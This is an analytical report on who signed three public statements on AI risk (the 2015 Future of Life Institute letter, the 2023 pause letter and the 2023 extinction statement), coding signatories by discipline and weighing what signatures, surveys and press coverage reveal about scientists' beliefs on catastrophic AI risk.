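# Who signed the public statements on AI risk, by discipline, and what their signatures show about scientists' beliefs

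## The three documents and the question put to them

Public statements on AI risk are short texts, usually written by a non-profit organisation, that researchers and public figures sign. Three come up often in arguments about whether scientists take severe AI risk seriously: an open letter of 2015 on making AI robust and beneficial, an open letter of March 2023 asking for a pause in training the largest systems, and a one-sentence statement of May 2023 on extinction. Each has a public list of signatories, and most entries give a job and an employer. Many of the famous signatories build AI systems or do research in machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data, but physicists, biologists, philosophers, economists and doctors signed too. Their signatures could be taken as evidence that worry about catastrophic AI risk (harm on the scale of human extinction, or of a pandemic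 or nuclear war) has spread well beyond the people who work on the technology. Whether the lists support that claim depends on what a signature shows about the signer's beliefs.

The earliest of the three documents is the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), or "the 2015 letter", which asked for more research on how to make AI systems do what people want. The institute is a non-profit founded in 2014 that works on large-scale risks from technology. The letter followed a private conference that the institute held with Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), according to CRASSH, a humanities and social science centre at the same university. Galef (2015) announced the letter on 11 January 2015 in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*. The institute's page now shows 11,251 signatures.

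Eight years later, on 22 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published another, far more demanding text, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* ("the pause letter"). It called on all AI laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that month. It also called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not act quickly. The letter has 31,810 signatures.

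The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, released its *Statement on AI Risk* ("the extinction statement") on 30 May 2023. Its single sentence places the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority, and does not call on any particular person or group to act. More than 350 people had signed it at its release, according to Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning*, and the list has grown since.

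### Why people cite the lists

The lists have already been used as evidence about scientists. In the United Nations' *Secretary-General Urges Broad Engagement from All Stakeholders*, a press briefing transcript, António Guterres said that "these scientists and experts" had declared AI an existential threat on a par with the risk of nuclear war. He was almost certainly referring to the extinction statement, which makes the somewhat weaker claim that extinction from AI is a risk that deserves priority. The Center for AI Safety, which organised that statement, emphasised the range of signers in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), calling them a "historic coalition" of AI experts together with physicists, climate scientists, pandemic scientists and members of several other professions. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, part of the online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and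 Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, cites the signatures and a survey of people at two machine-learning conferences as evidence that concern is widespread among AI researchers.

For disciplines further from AI, there is usually no survey to compare with the signatures. The big surveys of expert opinion have gone to people who work in AI. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) notes that the largest is by the research group AI Impacts, which questions thousands of authors from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. An epidemiologist or a solid-state physicist would not normally receive that questionnaire, and few researchers have given such people a comparable one.

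So the lists fill a gap by giving signatories' names and posts. For example, Stephen Luby, a professor of medicine at Stanford who works on infectious diseases, and Alan Robock, a professor of climate science at Rutgers, both signed the extinction statement. Their signatures are evidence about the two of them, but generalizing from that to infectious-disease medicine or climate science as a whole is problematic.

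### Evidence about a signer and evidence about a field

People often confuse what a signature shows about the person who signed with what a list of signatures shows about that person's field. These questions need different evidence, and a good answer to one can leave the other unanswered.

A signature is evidence of a belief only to the extent that people who hold the belief are more likely to sign than people who don't. The 2015 letter is therefore little evidence of belief in catastrophic risk, because someone who thinks extinction by AI is a fantasy can still want AI systems to work as intended and favour research to that end. Yann LeCun, then head of Facebook's AI laboratory, signed it. When the extinction statement came out, the Center for AI Safety remarked that leaders from Meta, Facebook's parent company, had not signed.

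A strongly worded statement is better evidence of what its signers believe, but some may still disagree with it. For *Why They're Worried* (2023), Struckman and Kupiec asked early signatories of the pause letter why they had signed. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, told them that he "disagreed with almost every line". His case shows that people could sign without agreeing, but the paper cannot show how common this was. It was written for an MIT course without peer review, and it drew on the 37 people who chose to reply to 143 emails. Within days of the letter's release, staff at the Future of Life Institute, which organised it, acknowledged in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that not all signatories agreed with them completely. They also wrote that the signers had no part in the drafting, apart from a few experts and heads of organisations whom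 the staff had consulted.

A signer can also sincerely endorse a statement but interpret it in an unexpected way. Martin Rees, the British astrophysicist, signed the extinction statement. He then told the *Mail*, in remarks that YouGov reproduced, that he worried less about a super-intelligent "takeover" than about over-reliance on large interconnected systems, whose failures could cascade through power grids and the internet into societal breakdown. That is a serious worry about catastrophe, but probably not the one most readers of the statement would attribute to him.

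Even if every physicist on the extinction list believes the sentence exactly as written, we still would not know what share of physicists agree with them, because the list gives no figure for how many people could have signed. A physicist who did not sign may have read the sentence and rejected it, agreed but preferred to keep quiet, or never heard of it. The Center for AI Safety itself says that people can find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks. If that is right, some people who agree with the sentence did not sign it.

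Not everyone had the same chance to sign. On the day of the 2015 announcement, CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) counted just over 70 signatories, including all three of CSER's founders and four of its advisers. Struckman and Kupiec report that the Future of Life Institute personally approached hundreds of researchers and people in industry weeks before it published the pause letter. On the extinction list, eight of eleven consecutive entries at one point are professors of physics, and psychologists cluster further down. This pattern would fit word spreading discipline by discipline, although the Center does not explain how it ordered the list. Signatories also selected themselves, so they may differ from colleagues who received the same email and did not sign.

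In July 2023 BCS, the British chartered institute for IT, circulated a letter whose signatories strongly disagreed with the doomsday predictions, Fortune (2023) reported. BCS's chief executive said they expected AI to become a "trusted co-pilot" in work, learning and healthcare. Someone who had seen only this letter might conclude that technologists are relaxed about AI, the opposite of what the extinction statement alone would suggest. Even if both lists of signatories are genuine, neither shows the balance of opinion in computing.

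### Who counts as a scientist outside machine learning

*Scientists outside machine learning* here means researchers in natural science, medicine, mathematics, social science or the humanities whose listed post is not in AI, machine learning or computer science. This broad definition includes philosophers and historians, so natural scientists always get a separate count. Readers who hear that "scientists" signed a warning are likely to picture physicists and biologists, and a total made up largely of philosophers would mislead them.

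This report codes each signatory by the field named in their listed title. If the post itself names no field, the report uses the one in the name of the department or institute, and if that names none either, the person stays uncoded. It does not consider reputation or publication record. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), a study of Swedish newspaper articles about AI, also sorted public voices by discipline. Computer scientists were the most common academic authors, but none of them wrote an article on long-term risk. Those articles came mostly from people in mathematics, economics or philosophy. The study covers one country's press over a short period, but its findings are a good reason not to treat "academics" as a single group.

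Some titles make the rule awkward to apply. Max Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, is a physicist who now does AI research. When *AI Magazine* printed the 2015 letter as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), his entry read "MIT, Professor of Physics". On the extinction list he is a professor at MIT's Center for AI and Fundamental Interactions. The rule therefore makes him a natural scientist in 2015 and an AI researcher in 2023. This roughly matches the change in his work, and anyone with the two lists can check the classification.

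Ahti-Veikko Pietarinen, by contrast, is a professor of philosophy at the Ethical and Theoretical AI Lab of Hong Kong Baptist University. He counts as a philosopher because his post names philosophy and only the lab's name mentions AI. James Mickens, a professor of computer science at Harvard, is harder to classify. The Center for AI Safety divides its signatories into "AI Scientists" and "Other Notable Figures", and it lists Mickens among the latter, presumably because he does not work on AI. The rule still places him in computer science, so he does not count as a scientist outside machine learning. This is a strict choice, but a title like his seldom shows how close to AI a computer scientist works, and the claim at issue concerns people in disciplines further from AI.

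The Center's two labels don't sort signatories by discipline, so they can't replace the coding, though they would be quicker to use. "Other Notable Figures" includes professors of physics, a congressman, an astronaut and the musician Grimes. "AI Scientists" includes Lionel Levine, whose listed title is associate professor of mathematics at Cornell, and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, whose entry gives two institutions (the University of Edinburgh and the Alan Turing Institute) but no field. Under the coding rule, Levine counts as a mathematician, which may be wrong if his research has moved to AI, and Kasirzadeh stays uncoded.

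The larger drawback is the number of people whose titles don't include a field. Huw Price signed the 2015 letter as Bertrand Russell Professor of Philosophy at Cambridge and the extinction statement as a distinguished professor emeritus at Bonn. Joshua Greene was an associate professor of psychology at Harvard on the first list and a professor at Harvard on the second. A coder who recognises these names could add the missing fields, but then only the well-known people in this group would be assigned a discipline. Leaving all of them uncoded treats everybody alike, but it makes the counts somewhat low for most fields.

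### What an anonymous survey does differently

In a survey, researchers choose a group, ask everyone in it the same question and publish totals without names. Someone who thinks the extinction sentence is wrong can tick "disagree" and be counted, but would only be absent from a list of signatures. Anonymity also removes some reasons for signing or refusing that have little to do with belief, such as wanting to support a colleague or fearing to look alarmist, though it cannot remove all social pressure.

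The extinction statement allows an unusually direct comparison with polls, because pollsters have used its exact sentence as a survey question. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) put the sentence to the audience of a book talk at Harvard, on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and compared the answers with two earlier polls that used the same wording. Agreement ranged from about 40% among Harvard undergraduates to 93% in the audience before the talk began, a difference that a list of signatures could not have shown because it records only agreement.

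Self-selection also affects surveys, including the one that produced the 93%. Its respondents had chosen to attend an evening talk on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and the speaker, Soares, co-wrote both the book and the study. The study also adds little to what is known about other disciplines. Of the 89 people who answered both before and after the talk, 8 were faculty or academic researchers and 23 worked in a scientific field outside academia, but the form did not ask which field. Kestin and Soares do report that about 180 people attended and 129 answered before the talk, so a reader can judge how much the missing answers might matter. The published lists don't show how many people saw a text and did not sign it.

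## The 2015 letter on robust and beneficial AI

Most of the 2015 letter is optimistic about AI. It begins with the field's recent successes, from speech recognition and machine translation to legged robots, and explains that once a system is good enough to sell, even a small improvement is worth a lot, so companies invest more. It then claims that AI research is advancing steadily and will affect society more and more, with benefits that might include an end to disease and poverty. It alludes to risk only when it recommends research on how to gain these benefits "while avoiding potential pitfalls".

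The letter calls for more work on making capable AI systems robust and beneficial, because "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". This work would need economists, lawyers and philosophers as well as computer scientists. The letter does not mention extinction or catastrophe, and it does not contain the words "risk", "danger", "safety" or "superintelligence" (the usual name for AI far more capable than people).

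A signer therefore agreed only that AI would matter more, that research on keeping it beneficial was worth doing now, and that there were concrete problems to start on. The letter gives no probability of a bad outcome and contains no call to slow down. This fits the attitude of Tegmark (2015), who wrote in *Let's Get Prepared!* that the most interesting question about AI was what people do about it, not what they think about it. He reportedly circulated the letter to find common ground between researchers who saw superintelligent AI as a threat to humanity's existence and others who felt that one-sided coverage of such threats was harming their field's reputation.

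The letter came with a longer document on research priorities. Griffin (2015), in *Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and others call for research to avoid dangers*, listed driverless cars, autonomous weapons, machine ethics and privacy among its topics. The document also covers the fear that people could lose control of superintelligent systems, which might then threaten humanity, and whether such an outcome is possible at all. Signing the letter seems to have meant agreeing, at most, that someone should study this question. The letter refers to the document only for examples of useful research, and the Future of Life Institute says in its abstract that the examples are not an exhaustive list.

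### How many people signed

The published totals range from about 70 to more than 11,000 because the list stayed open and people counted at different times. On 11 January 2015, CSER described the 70 or so signatories as AI scientists and AI safety researchers. A day later, *Scientists urge artificial intelligence safety focus* (2015) and Griffin both reported hundreds of signers, and Griffin added that anyone could sign. Sometime in 2015, the University of Georgia's *Newsletter 2015* (2015) put the total above 6,000. When *AI Magazine* printed the Future of Life Institute's letter in its Winter 2015 issue, the editor reported nearly 7,000 signers at press time.

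The Future of Life Institute's page has two signature totals, "over 8,000" in the text and 11,251 on a counter. The most likely explanation is that the counter kept running while nobody updated the text. The page also gives the letter's publication date as 28 October 2015, more than nine months after its release, probably because the date comes from a later version of the page.

The first signers were mostly people whom the organisers knew or had approached, while the thousands who followed could add themselves online. The editor of *AI Magazine* noted that they described themselves as students, artists, filmmakers, futurists and chief executives as well as physicists and computer scientists. Citing the 11,251 signers as a count of scientists therefore overstates the letter's scientific support by an unknown amount.

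According to its signatories page, the Future of Life Institute puts every published signature through an email check, filters for spam and duplicates, and a staff review. It calls a signature "verified" if it has also been in direct contact with the signer or the signer has declared their support publicly. These steps should catch most invented or repeated names, though they are the institute's present practice and it may have worked differently in January 2015. The institute does not mention checking job titles, so the accuracy of an entry like "professor of physics" depends on what the signer typed, unless the person is well known or the staff had dealt with them.

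### The early signatories by field

*AI Magazine* listed only the first 112 signatories, in the order they signed, and gave a job title or employer for most of them. The count below is this report's own and follows the coding rule set out earlier.

| Field named in the entry | Signatories | Who they are |
|---|---|---|
| AI, machine learning, computer science and related computing | 46 | Stuart Russell, Yann LeCun, Oren Etzioni and others |
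| Physics and astronomy | 6 | Anthony Aguirre, Stephen Hawking, Martin Rees, Marin Soljačić, Max Tegmark, Frank Wilczek |
| Philosophy | 2 | Nick Bostrom, Huw Price |
| Psychology and cognitive science | 2 | Margaret Boden, Joshua Greene |
| Economics | 1 | Erik Brynjolfsson |
| Law | 1 | Ryan Calo |
| Statistics | 1 | Viktoriya Krakovna |
| No field named | 53 | Staff of companies and research institutes, and academics listed without a subject |
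| Total | 112 | |

Thirteen of the 112 people on the early list are scientists outside machine learning, if law counts as a social science and Krakovna, then a doctoral student, counts as a researcher. Six of them, about 5% of the list, are natural scientists, all in physics or astronomy. None of the thirteen is a medical doctor, chemist or climate scientist.

The first row includes four people who do not strictly meet the rule. The entries for Eric Horvitz, Peter Norvig, Dan Roth and Moshe Vardi connect them to computing only through a learned society, a journal or a textbook. Moving them to the bottom row would not change any of the other numbers.

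The bottom row is the main weakness of the count. Thirteen of its 53 entries give a university or college but no subject. Two of these belong to Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who are among the best-known machine-learning researchers and who both later signed the extinction statement. Another belongs to the geneticist George Church, whose entry reads only "Harvard & MIT". Coding signatories by reputation would make Church the list's only biologist and its seventh natural scientist. It would also add Ajay Agrawal to the economists, and James Moor, Vincent Müller and Toby Ord to the philosophers. The number of philosophers would more than double, but natural scientists would still make up only about 6% of the list. Boris Debic, Google's Chief History Officer, does not count as a historian under either method, because his title is a company job.

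At least seven of these thirteen scientists had founded or advised one of the two organisations behind the letter, the Future of Life Institute and CSER. Of the six physicists and astronomers, Tegmark and Aguirre had co-founded the institute, Rees had co-founded CSER, and Hawking advised CSER. The other two, Wilczek and Soljačić, were physics professors at MIT, like Tegmark. Among the remaining seven scientists, Krakovna had co-founded the institute, Price had co-founded CSER, and Boden advised CSER. Organisers naturally begin a list with themselves and their friends, so the early list is poor evidence that concern about AI had spread among physicists generally.

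None of this makes the physicists' concern insincere. An article that three of them, Hawking, Tegmark and Wilczek, wrote with Russell shows what they feared far better than their signatures do. The University of Georgia newsletter quotes their complaint that society was treating the prospect of superintelligent AI as casually as if it had answered an alien civilisation's notice of arrival with "call us when you get here". The newsletter mentions that all four also signed the 2015 letter, which it calls "rather modest".

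### Signers who rejected the alarm

Some of the letter's best-known signers publicly rejected fears of superintelligence, LeCun most clearly. A few weeks after the letter came out, he told Popular Science (*Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better*, 2015) that Elon Musk's comparison of AI with nuclear weapons was "exaggerated", but also that people had misinterpreted it. *Reply to LeCun on AI safety* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reproduces a Facebook post in which LeCun called an AI apocalypse "extremely unlikely" and said any risk of one would be at least a few decades off. He wrote that it would take many stupid engineering mistakes at once, like building a car with a 1,000-horsepower engine and no brakes.

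LeCun had labelled the post not really serious. Muehlhauser, who had signed the letter as head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought LeCun was joking only about his proposed remedy, a specialised AI built to destroy the bad one. He was probably right, because LeCun kept saying much the same thing seriously. LeCun (2019) argued in *Don't Fear the Terminator* that AI never had to evolve and so never developed the survival instinct that makes animals want to dominate others. A later TIME interview, *Yann LeCun*, reports that he has dismissed existential fears about AI as "preposterous".

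Muehlhauser answered that the worry is about a capable system doing great harm as it pursues a badly specified goal, and that hardly anyone fears a malevolent machine. This is a serious reply to LeCun's argument, but it does not affect what his signature shows. LeCun signed even though he believed the apocalypse was very unlikely. In a comment quoted in Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, he explained that even a remote and improbable danger deserves some thought and some guidelines, much as biologists set up ethics panels before genetic engineering was common.

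Etzioni, then chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, published an essay in December 2014, before he signed the letter, arguing that AI would empower people, not exterminate them. SeekingEternity posted the essay for discussion on the forum LessWrong in *AI will empower us not exterminate us*. In May 2015, Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* quoted his objection to the "dystopian vision" of AI. In his view, this vision confuses intelligence with autonomy, since a program can be very good at a task without wanting to do anything else.

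Other signers were less dismissive but hardly alarmed. Bart Selman, a Cornell computer scientist who contributed to the letter, spoke to Popular Science a few days after its release for *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015). He would not rule out an AI takeover, but said it was "not that big of a worry for us". He was concerned about software that reaches its assigned goal in an unexpected way, such as a mortgage company's program that breaks privacy law by digging too far into an applicant's data. Toby Walsh, a professor of AI in Sydney, later called Musk's warnings "alarmist" in Discover's *Artificial Intelligence Experts Respond to Elon Musk's Dire Warning for U.S. Governors*, partly because a healthy research community was already working on the problem, which was roughly what the letter had asked for.

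Musk also signed the letter. In the week of its release, he gave $10 million for research to keep AI beneficial, which the Future of Life Institute distributed as grants. He said one could construct scenarios in which civilisation never recovers. Popular Science added a note to its article admitting that it had underplayed the institute's interest in superintelligence. Since Musk and LeCun both signed, we can infer almost nothing from a signature about where the signer stood between them.

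### Etzioni's poll of AAAI Fellows

Etzioni later tried to measure what senior AI researchers thought. In March 2016 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main American society, sent an anonymous survey on his behalf to 193 of its Fellows, whom it honours for sustained contributions. The survey gave them Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and its only question was when they thought "we will achieve" it. The figures come from AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, a summary of his article in *MIT Technology Review*.

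Eighty of them (41%) answered. None chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years, and 25% chose never. Etzioni described 25 years as beyond the foreseeable horizon and concluded that few experts saw AI as a threat to humanity.

Dafoe and Russell, in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, objected that the survey had not asked whether superintelligence was a threat. Etzioni inferred that experts weren't worried from their answers about when it would arrive, which only works if a disaster more than 25 years away is nothing to worry about. By that standard, they wrote, we should ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change too. Russell, one of the field's most prominent worriers, had received the survey and ticked "more than 25 years", so Etzioni's reading counted him as a sceptic. They also pointed out that the same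 numbers would have supported the headline that 75% of experts think superintelligence is inevitable.

Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell also objected that Bostrom, whose surveys Etzioni wanted to refute, had asked about harm. They reported that more than half of the respondents in Bostrom's survey of the 100 most-cited AI researchers saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out "on balance bad" or "extremely bad". This is better evidence on the question than Etzioni's, but it doesn't measure how likely respondents thought extinction was, because it combines bad outcomes with catastrophic ones. Dafoe was not neutral either, since a notice from FHI, the Oxford institute that Bostrom directed, lists him as a research associate.

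In a published response, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous Fellow who had compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He defended the poll as unique data and said that he still disagreed with his critics on many details. He was right that it was useful to ask the Fellows. The poll is reasonable evidence that few of them expected superintelligence soon, although the 113 who did not reply may have thought differently. Dafoe and Russell clearly had the stronger argument about whether the Fellows feared it.

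The poll does not show what the letter's signers believed either. Many AAAI Fellows signed the letter, according to the editor of *AI Magazine*, but the poll was anonymous, so nobody can match the answers to the names. A Fellow could have signed in 2015 and answered "never" in 2016 without contradiction, since the letter does not state that superintelligence will ever exist.

### How the press and commentators used it

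News reports made the letter sound stronger than it was. Statt's CNET report, *Artificial Intelligence Experts Sign Open Letter to Protect Mankind From Machines* (2015), opened with a "sociopathic supercomputer" that might enslave mankind and described the letter as a pledge to keep AI from growing beyond human control. Silicon Republic's *Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking sign deal* (2015) went further and said the signers had promised that AI would not end humanity. The letter contains no pledge, promise or deal. TechCentral.ie's *Science and tech giants warn of perils of AI* (2015) was milder, but "perils" is still much stronger than the letter's phrase, "potential pitfalls".

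Most of the stories led with Hawking and Musk, who had both already warned that AI could destroy humanity. Reporters seem to have interpreted the letter in light of those warnings. Latin Post's *Tesla CEO Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking Warn of Artificial Intelligence Dangers* (2015) even credited the two men with issuing it. The article that stayed closest to the text was the University of Washington press office's *UW's Calo, Weld advocate research for 'robust, beneficial' artificial intelligence* (2015), which led with two signers from the university, a law professor and a computer scientist, and reported that they wanted more research.

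Krakovna, one of the organisers, told Popular Science that she was alarmed by the coverage's fixation on superintelligence. She said the institute had wanted to show that AI researchers were responsible people trying to build beneficial systems. The magazine's writer also complained that neither CNET nor the BBC had quoted anyone who worked on the letter. He considered fear of superintelligence hysteria, but he was right about the letter's tone, and others came to agree. In *To Fear AI, or Not, That Is the Question*, Brustein (2023) called the documents from the 2015 meeting "predominantly upbeat".

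Within a few months people were arguing about which experts were worried, and both sides cited signatories of the letter. In May 2015 the writer Ramez Naam noted on the economics blog Marginal Revolution that Musk, Hawking and Bill Gates were not AI researchers, and he presented the views of people who were, including Etzioni and LeCun. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander responded on his blog, Slate Star Codex, with a list of eminent AI researchers who had expressed concern. Five of the ten living people on his list (Russell, Shane Legg, Steve Omohundro, Murray Shanahan and Andrew Davison) are also among the 112 names in *AI Magazine*.

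Alexander mostly relied on what the researchers had said or written, which is much better evidence than a signature. But for Legg and the other founders of the AI company DeepMind, he also cited their signatures on the institute's "petition on AI risks", a description that overstates the concern the letter expresses. Legg had said elsewhere that he expected serious risks from advanced AI, so the conclusion about him doesn't depend on his signature. Drawing the same conclusion from LeCun's or Etzioni's signature would have been wrong.

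Alexander concluded more broadly that the two camps differed less than their rhetoric suggested, since both wanted a few capable people to start working on the problem and neither wanted to ban AI research. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the letter, republished part of his post. Its *What AI Researchers Say About Risks From AI* (2015) summarised the common position as agreement that hype is bad and research into potential risks is good. That summary fairly describes what people had signed in January, and both LeCun and Russell could have accepted it.

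## The 2023 letter asking for a pause

The pause letter makes several claims, and a person could sign it because of any one of them. The Future of Life Institute opens by stating that AI systems with "human-competitive intelligence" can pose profound risks to society and humanity. It then asks whether we should let machines flood our information channels with propaganda, automate away all the jobs, develop nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber and replace us, or risk losing control of our civilisation. Chatbots no smarter than those of 2023 could spread propaganda and cause job losses. Replacement by nonhuman minds would be a catastrophe on the largest scale, but the letter gives no estimate of how likely it is and never uses the word "extinction".

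The letter's demands are also separable. It asks for a pause that is public and verifiable and includes all the key developers. During the pause, the laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, strict enough that any system following them would be safe beyond a reasonable doubt. The letter explicitly exempts AI development in general and objects only to the race towards ever-larger models. It also asks developers to work with governments on measures that could be adopted without a pause: new regulators, tracking of very large computing facilities, watermarks that distinguish synthetic material from real, audits, liability for harm caused by AI, and public money for safety research.

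Someone who mainly wanted liability law could therefore sign next to someone who expected machines to take over. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the letter, told readers in its FAQ of 31 March 2023 that it was "OK" to think artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at almost any task) was hype, because people could already do harm with existing systems. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, for example, signed but disagreed with people who worried that machines would soon be smart enough to improve themselves, according to GBH's *Tech leaders urge a pause in the out-of-control artificial intelligence race* (2023).

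A signature on the pause letter is still better evidence of worry than one on the 2015 letter, because someone who thought AI development was going well would have had little reason to sign a text that called it an out-of-control race. But we can't tell from the signature what the person was worried about.

### Totals and false names

Counts of the letter's signatures vary widely by date and source. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* gave more than 1,800 on 31 March. The institute's FAQ, dated the same day, lists over 1,800 chief executives and over 1,500 professors, which makes more than 3,300 people from those two groups alone. The institute was still updating the FAQ, so these figures may be from a later day, or they may include signatures the institute had received but not yet published. A year after the letter's release, Aguirre (2024), in *The Pause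 Letter*, put the total at more than 30,000, which fits the 31,810 now on the institute's page. Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, the MIT students who surveyed early signatories, wrote in a short summary of their study that over 50,000 people had quickly signed. That figure is hard to reconcile with the published total unless it includes many signatures the institute never accepted.

Some of the early signatures were fake. The institute had planned to release the letter under embargo, but people shared it on social media too early, and anyone who found the form could enter any name. Commenters on the LessWrong post *FLI open letter* noticed an entry for Xi Jinping that misspelled "People's Republic" and listed several foreign decorations. They also found the name of Yann LeCun, who had signed in 2015 but not this time. One commenter thought somebody was deleting fake entries as they were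 discovered. Another suggested checking the email addresses of prominent signers, even if this delayed listing them by a day or two. The blogger Zvi, in *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter*, reported that concern about fake signatures led to a halt while the organisers dealt with the problem.

By 31 March the institute had acknowledged that people had maliciously added other people's names to the list. It said it had improved its process and that all the signatories at the top of the list were genuine, but it gave no such assurance about the thousands of names further down.

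The blog Career Settler's *List of Signatories in the Letter* reproduces an early copy of the list, with 1,377 entries and errors that the institute's present checks should catch. Craig Peters, chief executive of Getty Images, is both number 13 and number 68. Four consecutive professors appear again in the same order a few lines later. The description "Retired Senator; Board Member, American Academy of Science; PhD Stanford" appears beside the former US senator Timothy Wirth at number 330 and beside someone else at number 652. Such errors are a small part of the list and hardly affect a count of physicists, but they are a reason not to treat the total as an exact number of people.

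### The early names by field

The institute's FAQ sorts signatories only into chief executives and professors, without giving the professors' subjects. The early copy has enough detail, at least near the top, to count signatories by field. The table below gives the count for the first 100 entries, using this report's coding rule.

| Field named in the entry | Entries | Who they are |
|---|---|---|
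| Physics and astronomy | 8 | Anthony Aguirre, Robert Brandenberger, Pablo Jarillo-Herrero, Berndt Mueller, Tor Nordam, Max Tegmark, Christoph Weniger, John Wettlaufer |
| Chemistry | 1 | Richard Compton |
| Biology | 1 | Michael Gillings |
| Medicine | 1 | Emilia Javorsky |
| Philosophy and ethics | 3 | Danielle Allen, Steve Petersen, Peter Reiner |
| All others | 86 | AI researchers, computer scientists, engineers, executives, campaigners, and academics listed without a subject |
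| Total | 100 | |

Fourteen of the 100 are scientists outside machine learning, and ten of these are natural scientists. The early 2015 list had six natural scientists among 112 people, so their share roughly doubled, although both numbers are small.

Fewer of the physicists who signed in 2023 also had ties to the organisers. In 2015, four of the six physicists and astronomers had founded or advised one of the two organisations behind the letter. Of the eight in 2023, only Tegmark and Aguirre list a post at the Future of Life Institute. Brandenberger at McGill, Mueller at Duke and Jarillo-Herrero at MIT are professors of physics with no stated connection to it. The 2023 signatures are therefore somewhat better evidence that the concern had spread to physicists outside the organisers' circle, though the institute invited hundreds of people to sign before publication and may well have invited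 these physicists.

John Hopfield, the most eminent physicist near the top of the list, does not count as a physicist under the rule because his entry reads "Princeton University, Professor Emeritus, inventor of associative neural networks", which names no department and, if anything, points to AI. The rule also excludes the physicist Lawrence Krauss, listed as president of a foundation, and the neuroscientist Christof Koch, listed as a chief scientist at the Allen Institute, because their entries name no subject. Coding by reputation would raise the number of natural scientists from ten to thirteen.

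The letter lists Tegmark as a professor of physics, so he counts as a natural scientist here, but under the same rule he counts as an AI researcher on the extinction statement two months later. His work cannot have changed much between March and May, so the difference probably comes from how he or the organisers wrote his title.

In the whole early copy, about 30 entries name physics or astronomy and about 10 name a life science. The astronomers include Priyamvada Natarajan, who chaired the department at Yale, and J. Craig Wheeler, a former president of the American Astronomical Society. Some of the physicists work at the same university. Three are at the University of Michigan, counting one whose chair also covers electrical engineering and computer science, and two are theoretical physicists at Chalmers University of Technology. We would expect this if people signed after hearing about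 the letter from a colleague, but it could also be chance.

Nearly all of these physicists and astronomers are in the first 450 entries. Most of the professors in this copy appear before the software engineers, students and people with no listed occupation, so the share of scientists falls quickly down the list. Natural scientists make up 10% of the first 100 entries but about 3% of all 1,377. Neither percentage can be extended to the full list, because more than 30,000 people signed after this copy was made and the share of scientists among them is unknown.

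### What early signatories said they meant

Struckman and Kupiec's study is the most direct evidence about why people signed. According to MIT News, the two students contacted the first hundred signatories. They sent 143 emails, and the 37 people who replied gave interviews or filled in questionnaires. All 37 read and approved how the paper represented them, which makes misquotation unlikely but also gave them a chance to soften anything they regretted.

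The paper reports that only "a few" of the participants shared the letter's concern with threats to humanity's existence, while many cared far more about problems AI was already causing. Moshe Vardi told the students that doomsday "is not upon us". At the other extreme, James Koppel, a software researcher, thought that nobody could safely develop systems more powerful than GPT-4, and that even a 1% chance of wiping out humanity would be reason enough not to try.

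The paper gives no figure more precise than "a few", partly because none of the statements in the questionnaires was about extinction. People rated statements from 1 to 5, including whether a moratorium was necessary, whether one would happen and whether the letter reflected their own thoughts. The statements closest to the subject of extinction were about whether AI would do more good than harm and whether AI with the wrong goals was a greater concern than AI in the wrong hands. A signer who privately put the risk of extinction at 10% but preferred to talk about jobs might therefore look unworried in the results.

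Journalists slightly overstated the finding. MIT News quotes *Wired*'s report that relatively few of the signers "were actually worried about AI posing a looming threat to humanity". The word "looming" leaves open whether they worried about a more distant threat. Vardi declined to say whether doomsday was coming, and wanted people to deal with present dangers first. His answer shows his priorities, but he could still have thought a catastrophe was possible in the long run.

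Struckman and Kupiec wrote that many of the signatories in their study neither expected a pause nor advocated one. Alessandro Perilli, who signed as an AI researcher, told them he did not want OpenAI or any other company to stop what it was doing. He wanted regulators to be able to inspect the training data and the training process. Joe Kwon, who works on making models behave predictably in unfamiliar situations, said he would be happy if the letter drew attention to risks and regulation, even if the moratorium failed.

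These signers saw the letter mainly as a way to influence other people. Some blamed competition more than the developers themselves, and hoped the letter would give cautious companies an excuse to slow down without looking weak. Others wanted to hurry regulators along, or to correct the public's view of AI as either a miracle or an apocalypse. Ricardo Baeza-Yates, a computer scientist, signed partly because he thought the famous names already on the letter could give it a public impact, so his signature was not independent of theirs.

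The participants all thought companies were developing and releasing advanced systems too fast, and that this was potentially very dangerous. None would have left AI entirely to the free market. Andrew Barto, one of the founders of reinforcement learning (training by reward), complained that a civil engineer with a new way to build bridges would not simply build one and let the public try it. Most brought up lost jobs. Others described voice-cloning scams, AI in weapons, and people growing attached to chatbots. Very few mentioned the environment.

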